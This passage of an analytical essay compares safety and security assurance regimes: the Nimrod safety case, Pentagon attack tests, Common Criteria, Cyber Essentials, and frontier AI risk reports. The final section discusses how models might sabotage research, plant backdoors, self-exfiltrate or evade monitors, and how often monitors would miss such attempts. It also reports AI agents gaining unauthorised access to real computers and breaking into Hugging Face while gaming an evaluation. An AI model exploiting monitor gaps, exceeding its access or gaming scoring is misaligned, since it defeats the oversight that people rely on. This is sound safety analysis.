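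H73 also shows that writing down a doubt isn't enough. BAE had already recorded this fatal hazard as unresolved, and under Assurance 2.0 it might have become an unresolved defeater buried in a long document. Searching for doubts helps only if someone outside the project can refuse to accept the safety case until the important ones are answered.

### Can reviewers tell a good argument from a bad one?

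Even diligent experts disagree widely about how safe a system is. Graydon describes an exercise in which Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate how likely a sample system was to fail. After the experts saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers, three still doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine ranged over two or three orders of magnitude. One expert's approval is weak evidence, since the ministry could have got a very different answer from another.

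That exercise tested numerical estimates, not whether reviewers notice a flaw in an argument. A researcher could test that directly and cheaply by taking a real safety case, changing the summary so that it describes an open hazard as closed, and counting how many reviewers check the log. The ministry could have run this test on QinetiQ in 2004, and would have learned that its adviser wasn't reading the reports.

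There is little research on whether safety cases work. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) examines how several popular ideas about safety developed, using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test of a healthy research programme, which requires new versions of a theory to make surprising predictions, some of which come true. Safety cases do badly on this test, since two decades of papers produced new notations and guidance but the review found "a near-total absence of evaluation". It also found that Leveson's own accident model, STAMP, had made no theoretical progress since 2004, although many authors had published examples of its use. Someone who gives up safety cases because of Leveson's criticism therefore has no better-tested method to turn to.

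The manifesto defines "safety work" as work that safety staff do or direct and that a business could often operate without. In a 2018 paper, Rae, Provan and other colleagues had used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. The Nimrod safety case is an extreme example because it also gave people a reason to stop worrying.

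Rae and colleagues want researchers to find out how much safety work is clutter by spending less time on accidents and more time watching people do their jobs. Accidents are rare and unusual, and researchers mostly learn about them from investigators who have already decided what mattered. Someone sitting in the Nimrod handover meeting could have recorded who had read the reports and what questions they asked. A researcher could also follow a safety case for a year and list every repair, design change or flying restriction that resulted from it. An empty list would be strong evidence of clutter. Rae and colleagues acknowledge that their manifesto is partly personal opinion, and it doesn't measure how common clutter is. Without more studies, we also can't rule out that many safety cases do some good.

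### Did British practice improve?

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted short, readable documents, one for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety.

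According to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations within two months. The most important was to create a regulator independent of the teams that buy and support aircraft, and this became the Military Aviation Authority. The ministry also agreed to appoint a chief engineer for each organisation that operates aircraft, and to make named individuals responsible for the risks of flying.

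Safety cases themselves were harder to reform. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* acknowledges that "all too often" they were still collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim. The authority's auditors found that people didn't properly understand how to develop or use them. The authority commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the review.

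The authority accepted the study's recommendations, including one that it examine the safety case at important stages of a project and before a new aircraft joins the military register. This could be a big improvement, because a regulator can refuse an aircraft much more easily before it enters service than after 30 years of flying.

The new name didn't last. The manual calls the documents safety cases and defines one as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that an aircraft is safe, which is almost the wording Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. Leveson could fairly object that, under this definition, authors must still argue for a conclusion chosen in advance.

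Technical guidance now also covers the hazard that destroyed XV230. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) explains how to look for systems that are dangerous because they are too close together, such as a fuel coupling and a hot duct. The people responsible for a military aircraft must now show that they have reduced such risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Outside aviation, the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod safety case's shortcomings.

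All this shows that the rules are better and the regulator is stronger, but it is still evidence about process. Evidence of how often the authority has rejected a safety case, and what the operator then changed on the aircraft, would be more convincing. The pressures that distracted the Nimrod team also remain. In Defence Equipment and Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), published for the twentieth anniversary, a director of engineering at the ministry wrote that the ministry was again facing "significant resource challenges", and that these must not become a distraction from safety.

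## US government security approvals: when they find weaknesses and when they count documents

Before a US government agency runs a new computer system, a senior official must formally accept the security risk. This acceptance is called an authorization to operate. The official rarely examines the system in person and relies on documents that other people have prepared, as the managers of the Nimrod safety case did. But an official who doubts the documents can hire people to try to break in. The Pentagon has tested many of its own weapons this way, so outsiders can compare what the owners believed about their systems with what attackers could do to them.

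### One system, from category to signature

Most agencies follow the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose the Army wants a new system that mechanics will use to order vehicle parts. A few administrators will be able to change anyone's orders or permissions.

1. **Prepare.** The Army decides who is responsible for the system and how it will manage the risks.
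2. **Categorize.** Staff judge how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made the system unavailable. A list of orders might reveal which units are getting ready to move, so they could rate the harm as moderate.
3. **Select.** Staff choose security measures, called controls, from a NIST catalogue. Examples are limiting what each user can do, encrypting messages and keeping logs.
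4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and describe in writing how they did it. The system can also "inherit" controls, as NIST calls it. If it runs in an Army data centre, for instance, the guards at the door count towards its security.
5. **Assess.** An assessor determines whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired results.
6. **Authorize.** A senior official reads the assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Known weaknesses go into a "plan of action and milestones", which gives dates for fixing them.
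7. **Monitor.** Staff keep checking the controls and reassess the risk when the system or the threats change.

The framework makes sense in principle. No system is completely secure, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and it helps to know who decided. But the official's decision can only be as good as the assessment in step 5.

NIST asks the assessor to determine three things, each of which needs different evidence. The assessor can often check that a control is in place just by reading the security plan. Checking that it works takes a test, such as logging in as a mechanic and trying to open an administrator's page. Checking that all the controls together keep intruders out requires someone to try to break in by any route available. NIST's guidance lets assessors examine documents, interview staff or test the system. Examining documents takes the least effort, so an assessor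 with hundreds of controls to check has a strong reason to rely on it heavily.

Documenting a weakness can also substitute for fixing it. Once the plan of action lists the weakness, the official can authorize the system on the understanding that someone will fix it later.

### What the Pentagon's own attackers found

The clearest evidence comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon test teams attacked major weapon systems in the later stages of development. Nearly all of these systems had weaknesses that could have compromised their missions.

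The testers didn't need sophisticated techniques. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged, so the testers looked it up online. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

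The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators weren't suspicious because it often crashed anyway. On another system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

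Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials at one Pentagon agency had no test results and instead offered a list of the controls they had applied. Other officials thought that controls were necessary but not sufficient, and that attack tests were a better guide to security than compliance documents.

Some officials objected that the tests were unfair because testers received design information that an enemy wouldn't have. The test organisations replied that a real enemy could spend months or years finding this out, whereas most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours. Testers also generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and didn't attack some kinds of equipment. These limits make the successful attacks more worrying, since a stronger attacker with more time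 would presumably have done at least as well.

The results are weaker evidence about the Risk Management Framework. The Pentagon began applying its main cybersecurity policies to weapons only in about 2014, and many of the weapons tested had started out with no high-level security requirements. GAO said it was too early to tell whether the newer policies were working. The tests show that a list of controls was a poor guide to a weapon's security, but not how secure a weapon would be if its designers had followed the framework from the start.

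Some later tests were more encouraging. The Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E) carried out 49 cyber assessments in the 2022 financial year. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that even partial use of "zero trust" could help if well-trained people were defending the system. Zero trust means checking every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. DOT&E reported that attackers in the next year's tests still found weaknesses that could have degraded military missions.

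An attack test can also give false comfort, because a failed attack shows only that the team couldn't get in with the time and tools it had. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from 2019, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's attack teams and those of hostile states, and said that tests without a realistic enemy could leave people with "a false sense of confidence".

### Common Criteria: who pays the laboratory

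Governments also buy finished products, such as firewalls and operating systems, and want to avoid assessing each one from scratch. Under the Common Criteria scheme, a laboratory evaluates a product once and the participating countries are supposed to accept the result. The product gets an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. Higher levels require more documents and testing, and the highest also require some formal methods.

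In 2007 the National Research Council described how a typical evaluation worked. The vendor hired a contractor, who read the vendor's documents and source code and wrote the evidence that the scheme required. A second team of contractors, often from another department of the company that wrote the evidence, read it and reviewed the tests. At the levels used for most commercial products, the evaluators might also attack the product to look for obvious flaws. In the United States, people working for the National Security Agency then checked the evaluators' work. The evaluators worked mostly from documents written for them, so a product could pass even if they didn't understand it well.

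The vendor also pays the laboratory. Under the earlier American scheme, which ran from 1985 to 2000, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself at the taxpayer's expense. According to Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, this took two or three years, by which time the products were obsolete. European governments let vendors arrange their own evaluations, and the Common Criteria adopted that model. Vendors began looking for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. A European laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson writes that this never happened.

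Countries differ in strictness too. According to Anderson, people in the industry consider Germany almost impossibly difficult and say that Spain and Hungary let laboratories go easy on their clients. Britain withdrew from the scheme in 2019. Anderson criticises the scheme harshly but credits it with some success with specialised products such as smart cards. A committee of officials from European intelligence agencies kept those evaluations honest for a while. Their governments relied on the products, so they had a reason to care about more than the certificate.

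Vendors can make an evaluation easier by narrowing what it covers. They might have the start-up code evaluated and leave out most of the operating system, or exclude a troublesome feature from the "evaluated configuration". The result also depends on assumptions that a buyer who sees only the evaluation level would not know about. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a version of Windows that passed at level 4 on the assumption that its users would be well managed and not hostile.

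Some vendors were open about what their certificates meant. A representative of the security company Symantec said in the trade publication GCN (2007) that any software can contain vulnerabilities. The representative also said that nothing in the document setting out a product's security requirements gave customers confidence that the company had "done a good job in that area".

### Do better certificates mean fewer vulnerabilities?

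The National Research Council called software security certification "a dismal failure" because new vulnerabilities appeared every day and developers thought the schemes burdensome and ineffective. Graydon and Holloway cite the council's report for the criticism that the Common Criteria seemed to have little effect on the number of known vulnerabilities. But the council had no comparison group, so it couldn't rule out that certified products would have had even more vulnerabilities without the scheme.

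Janovsky and colleagues later collected 5,356 certificates and wrote software to match the certified products with entries in the US government's public vulnerability database. They found known vulnerabilities in 362 products, or about 7%. They then tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

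| How the assurance level relates to | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of vulnerabilities while the certificate was valid | −0.02 |
| Average severity of those vulnerabilities | −0.28 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from zero. The second suggests that vulnerabilities in products with higher levels tend to be somewhat less severe. Of the nine individual requirements behind the levels that the team examined, six were linked to lower severity, including those for independent testing and for searching the product for vulnerabilities. The requirements may be preventing some of the worst flaws, but products at higher levels may also be simpler or come from more careful companies. The study compares certified products only with each other, so it can't show what certification achieves compared with none. The British comparison of level A and level B aircraft code has the same limitation.

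The software could link only 13% of certificates to a product in the database, so many products that appear to have no vulnerabilities may have some that it missed. That could hide a real relationship. Popular products also attract more people looking for flaws. The team had to leave out smart cards because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database, so the study provides little evidence about the products for which the scheme may work best.

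Even certified smart-card chips have had serious flaws. In 2017, researchers revealed that some certified chips generated encryption keys weak enough for an attacker to work out the secret half. Estonia had used an affected chip in its national identity cards and learned of the problem shortly before an election in which people could use the cards to vote online.

Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 certificate updates for products in which vulnerabilities had appeared after certification. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation, and gave their reasons in a report that the public can't see. Such a flaw doesn't make the certificate inaccurate, but an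 attacker can still use it.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

The most favourable statistic for a security certificate concerns Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. The scheme asks organisations for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test the organisation's computers.

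The UK government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. But a firm that gets a certificate probably already has a competent IT department, and might have made few claims without the certificate.

If certified firms make 92% fewer claims, their rate is 8% of the rate for other firms. If the scheme had no effect, the firms that chose to join must already have been 12.5 times less likely to make a claim. That is a big difference for good management alone to explain, so the controls probably do some good. But if the firms that joined were already four times less likely to make a claim, the scheme would have cut their claims by 68%, not 92%. Certified firms may also differ in size or line of business, and if they made only a handful of claims, chance could have changed the figure a lot.

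A fairer comparison would use a large company that required all its suppliers to get the certificate, because careless suppliers would have to get it too. Counting incidents across all the suppliers before and after the requirement would remove much of the selection problem.

The scheme can work despite requiring so little because many attackers look for easy targets, such as a computer without the latest updates. GAO's testers got into weapon systems through equally basic mistakes. A short list of precautions that block common attacks can achieve more than a long list that nobody checks.

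### The rise and withdrawal of the signed form

The US government tried an even simpler check for the software it buys. A May 2021 presidential order led the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue memo M-22-18, which required agencies to get a signed statement from software producers. The producer had to declare that it followed certain secure development practices from a longer NIST list, but no one had to inspect the company or test its product.

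OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and says they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, diverted agencies from developing requirements to suit their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware and set its own assurance policy. Agencies may continue to use the form and may require producers to supply a list of the components in their software.

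Before the withdrawal, the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) reported that experts were dismayed. *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

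The most useful criticism came from Lipner, who runs SAFECode, a software industry group whose members might have been expected to welcome the change. *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* argues that the form was not especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and have the records. A single form also gave every agency the same baseline. If each agency now writes its own form, companies will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

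Lipner is probably right about the cost, but his argument suggests that the form did little for security at good companies, since they were following the practices anyway. Any benefit had to come from weaker companies that improved so they could sign honestly. There are no public figures on how many did. OMB was therefore justified in calling the form unproven, though its memo gives no evidence that separate policies at each agency will work better.

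The withdrawal won't provide much evidence either. Agencies that keep the form will buy many of the same products as agencies that drop it, so comparing them could show no difference even if the form has an effect.

### Other reforms

While OMB was dropping its form for software producers, the Pentagon was tightening the rules for its contractors. They already had to protect sensitive military information on their own computers, but many had only declared that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds a check, which contractors holding less sensitive information carry out themselves every year. At the next level, contractors must meet 110 requirements, and an outside assessor often has to confirm that they do. The Pentagon began adding CMMC to new contracts in November 2025 and planned to use outside assessors more widely from 10 November 2026.

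CMMC gives contractors some reason to take the signed form seriously, because a contractor without the right status can lose the contract. But the contractor chooses and pays the assessor, as vendors do under the Common Criteria. Conflict-of-interest rules stop assessors from judging their own consulting work, but they can't stop a contractor from looking for a lenient assessor. The Pentagon could measure leniency by reassessing a random sample of contractors itself, then publish how far each assessor's results differed from its own.

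Other reforms try to replace written descriptions with data. FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal use, so that each agency doesn't have to start its own review from scratch. In March 2025 it announced FedRAMP 20x, under which providers rely much more on automated checks of their systems and less on long documents. The Pentagon's Software Fast Track, also launched in 2025, aims to speed up authorizations by using outside security assessments and information about a program's components. That September the Pentagon criticised its version of the Risk Management Framework for relying too much on static checklists and announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The replacement is meant to use more automation and constant monitoring.

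The change was still under way in 2026. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) lists the Risk Management Framework among the processes whose data the testing office hopes to use.

Automation should help a lot with some kinds of flaw. A program can check every hour whether each computer has its updates, while a yearly screenshot shows only that one computer had them on one day. But a program checks only what someone has programmed it to check, and an attacker can try something else.

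Attack tests can cover that gap, but DOT&E, the office that oversees them, has shrunk. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered it to cut its staff. It lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and some of the remaining officers now oversee weapons outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing. Some DOT&E staff fear that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. The GAO report raises the question of whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee programmes that take this route.

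DOT&E's plan to use data from the approval process may save effort, and it makes sense if those data include results from real tests. But if the data are mainly written claims that controls are in place, DOT&E would be basing its evaluation on the claims it is supposed to check. Another Pentagon testing office, DTE&A, recommends the reverse, using cyber test results to help assess controls and decide whether to authorize a system.

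### One flaw, three checks

An example from GAO shows how differently these methods can treat the same flaw. One weapon system limited what each user could do, as the rules required. But it sent its internal messages without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in as the administrator. Suppose the Army's parts-ordering system has the same flaw.

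| Check | Who could find the flaw | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form | The producer's own engineers, if they happened to look | Nothing, unless the flaw came to light later and someone could show that the signature was dishonest |
| Audited form | An assessor who looked at the messages instead of the security plan | The assessor marks a control as failed, and the official demands a repair, sets a date for one or accepts the risk |
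| Attack test | A tester with an ordinary user's account | The tester logs in as an administrator and reports how, and the programme decides what to do |

The form could be entirely truthful, because it covered how a company develops software, and a company can follow good practices and still make this mistake. Signing the form creates a legal risk for someone who lies, as false steel records did for Bradken, but it gives nobody a reason to look for honest mistakes.

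An audit would do better, but it could easily miss the problem. An assessor who checked whether the system restricted ordinary users would find that it did, because the restriction works until someone steals a password. To find the flaw, the assessor would also have to check whether internal messages were encrypted, and the engineers might have left that control out because they assumed nobody hostile would be inside the network.

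An attacker can find a failed control without knowing in advance which one it is. Reading network traffic is an obvious thing to try, and one readable password is enough. But attackers usually look for the easiest way in and may stop once they find it. An audit checks more controls and can find problems that no attacker needed to exploit, such as missing backups or a log nobody reads. It therefore makes sense to use both audits and simulated attacks, and to have someone test a random selection of the controls that the assessor has approved on paper.

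The Pentagon could also test its assessments by checking, for each weakness its attackers exploit, whether an assessor had marked the relevant control as satisfied. If that happened often, the assessments would be giving officials false confidence. If attackers mostly used weaknesses that were already in the plan of action, the assessors would be finding the problems, but the people responsible for repairs would not be fixing them.

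GAO found at least some cases in which known weaknesses had not been fixed. In one, an earlier assessment had identified 20 weaknesses in a weapon system, but the programme had corrected only one by the time a test team came back. The team used the others to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution but that it hadn't been put in place because of a contractor error.

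## How AI companies and governments apply these practices

AI developers have borrowed from all of these industries. The largest publish safety policies, write documents that resemble safety cases, and let outsiders test some of their models. They began voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers have since made some of these practices compulsory. Most of the effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

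### Company policies and the laws built on them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks of using them, lists similar policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others in *Updates*.

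In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as what it described as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The new version no longer requires the company to pause unilaterally. Instead, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from its models. According to the policy's revision history, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This option is much weaker than a duty to pause, because a company under pressure can decide not to use it.

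As GovAI points out, the company policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The most detailed duties are in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models, and developers who sign it agree to:

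- set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them
- assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks when they release it
- have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable
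- report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order a model off the European market. But each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas aviation guidance gives every manufacturer the same target for catastrophic failures.

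Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Regulators have few mature technical standards to refer to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and were written for systems that do one narrow task.

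### One risk report, claim by claim

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic planned to use only internally. The section on misalignment reads most like a safety case. It considers whether a model might deliberately tamper with an organisation's work in a way that could later lead to catastrophe.

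Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might do poor work on safety research while appearing to try, hide a backdoor in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic then breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause if unchecked × share of that harm the safeguards would miss

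It applies this to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Eight claims support the conclusion.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | They do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave |
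| 2. Known misalignment would do little catastrophic harm | The misbehaviour seen so far looks like overeager attempts to finish a task |
| 3. Severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments that made models misbehave on purpose, and tests before release |
| 4. Unnoticed misalignment limited to certain situations would do little harm | Similar to claim 3, but weaker |
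| 5. Safeguards would probably stop the harm in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring of how models behave inside Anthropic |
| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop the harm in claim 3 | The same monitoring, with less confidence |
| 7. The list of eight dangers is sufficient | Anthropic's own search for others |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone plants on purpose is low | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people would want to |

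Claim 1 supports most of the others. If models can't hide their intentions, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. If they can, both the tests and the monitoring may miss it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose models are bad at hiding, the chance of unnoticed severe misalignment is 1%, and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%. Now suppose models are good at hiding, and the figures are 20% and 90%. The product is 18%. If there is a one in ten chance that models are good at hiding, the overall figure is:

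0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 18% ≈ 1.9%

That is 19 times the first estimate, so a modest doubt about claim 1 affects the result more than everything else in the calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would also fail if claim 1 did.

A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Anthropic also relies on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but it admits to a mistake that made this reasoning less trustworthy. During training, the software that scores a model's answers sometimes had access to the written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of revealing what it is doing. The mistake affected 5.1% of training episodes for the model Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost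 all cases of this, and then found more.

### Would anyone notice?

Claim 5 relies on repetition. A model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably have to misbehave several times, and Anthropic expects to catch at least one attempt. If a monitor reads a share c of the model's activity and recognises a share d of the misbehaviour it reads, then:

chance of missing all k attempts = (1 − cd)^k

Anthropic has a monitor that reads everything for most users of its most common agent software, provided the model wrote out its reasoning, but it samples only 0.2% of some other internal activity. A monitor that recognises half of the misbehaviour it reads would miss five attempts in a row 3% of the time if it read everything, and 99.5% of the time if it read 0.2%.

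The formula also assumes that a model doesn't choose where to misbehave, but Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps. The monitors produce so many false alarms that a second filter has to remove most of them, and Mowshowitz notes that in two cases this filter also removed most of the real problems.

Events in 2026 tested Anthropic's ability to notice problems, though in cybersecurity evaluations rather than ordinary internal use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

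Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in records the first search had missed. In the letter, the members complained that Anthropic had withheld information they had asked for.

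Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a useful check, like planting a defect to see whether an inspector spots it. But a search that detects only 47% of real incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so this result can't rule out a search that misses half of them. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

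The section on biological weapons shows a simpler way for a safety case to fail, which is to describe a good safeguard accurately but be wrong about whether it is switched on. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests, but it ran contractors' conversations without them for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone had labelled the traffic as internal use. Anthropic has since changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

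### The weakest claim

Claim 7 is weaker than claim 1 because hardly any evidence supports it beyond Anthropic's own effort to think of dangers. Claims 2 to 6 cover only the eight dangers on the list, so they provide no evidence about any danger missing from it.

The list covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes or careless work. Mowshowitz objects that the worst incident of the summer did not fit well under intentional harm. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and did a lot of damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is a trivial goal.

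Anthropic could reply that the report covers only catastrophes and that this wasn't one. But an aircraft hazard analysis includes every way the nose might pitch down, intended or not. Claim 7 corresponds to the step where engineers check that they have dealt with every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby place the failure at that step in modern aircraft accidents where software played a part.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. It argued that its evidence probably still supported the lower rating, but chose the higher one because of recent incidents. That choice was sensible because the argument didn't cover those incidents. It also shows that the rating depends on judgement as well as on the eight claims.

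### What outside reviewers can see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports since October 2025, when Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR read the evidence closely enough to find that the February 2026 report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). QinetiQ, by contrast, never read the reports behind the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

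In the same review, METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not support its claim that the risk of automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim itself, but only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after Anthropic had released the model. An outside reviewer therefore did find the company's evidence inadequate, but it did so in May, about three months after the release, and the main result was that Anthropic prepared a revised document.

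METR's access has improved since then. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. On 15 October, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and would have no veto over their risk analysis.

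Readers still have to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to publish its main conclusions, but nobody else can check how it reached them.

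Anthropic's policy treats it as an early warning if AI doubles the speed of AI progress by doing the research. Anthropic believed that its July models hadn't reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had planned to finish certain protections, including ambitious security research, before its models crossed the threshold. But in May it postponed the first phase of that research from 15 May to 30 September to work on broader security improvements first, according to its safety roadmap. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, they did so before the new deadline for that phase.

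METR also tests companies' defences directly. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider trial for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from agents the companies use internally. As with the Pentagon's weapons, a defence's failure in such a test is better evidence than a list of the defences in place.

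### What AI safety cases leave out

Safety engineers complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the research in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and found that most of it deals only with whether to deploy a finished model. The usual argument is that developers tested the model and found nothing too dangerous. They write that in aerospace, engineering decisions throughout development make a system safe to use, and testing is only one step.

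According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers have neglected several parts of established practice:

- decisions during training, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data
- a hazard log, which records each danger and who has to deal with it
- a named person who accepts the risk that remains
- safety requirements worked out from the hazards
- the developer's organisation and culture, which one influential paper considers relevant only to less capable systems

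They think the last of these is backwards, because a more capable and less understood system needs a more careful organisation around it. They also criticise a published template that uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

One proposed alternative is a safety case that covers two hazards, deceptive models and models that help with weapons, from training through to use after release. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce it, then record and accept the risk that remains. British regulators usually ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company can stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This standard is hard to apply when the possible harm is the end of civilisation, because almost no cost would then be disproportionate.

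Some of the criticism applies less to Anthropic's August report, in which the company discusses training methods and admits several mistakes in them. The case for adopting the rest of the method isn't strong. Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, argue that if AI developers drop the established techniques, they can no longer appeal to the record of industries that use them. That is right, but a 2020 paper Habli co-wrote found little proof that safety cases improve safety anywhere.

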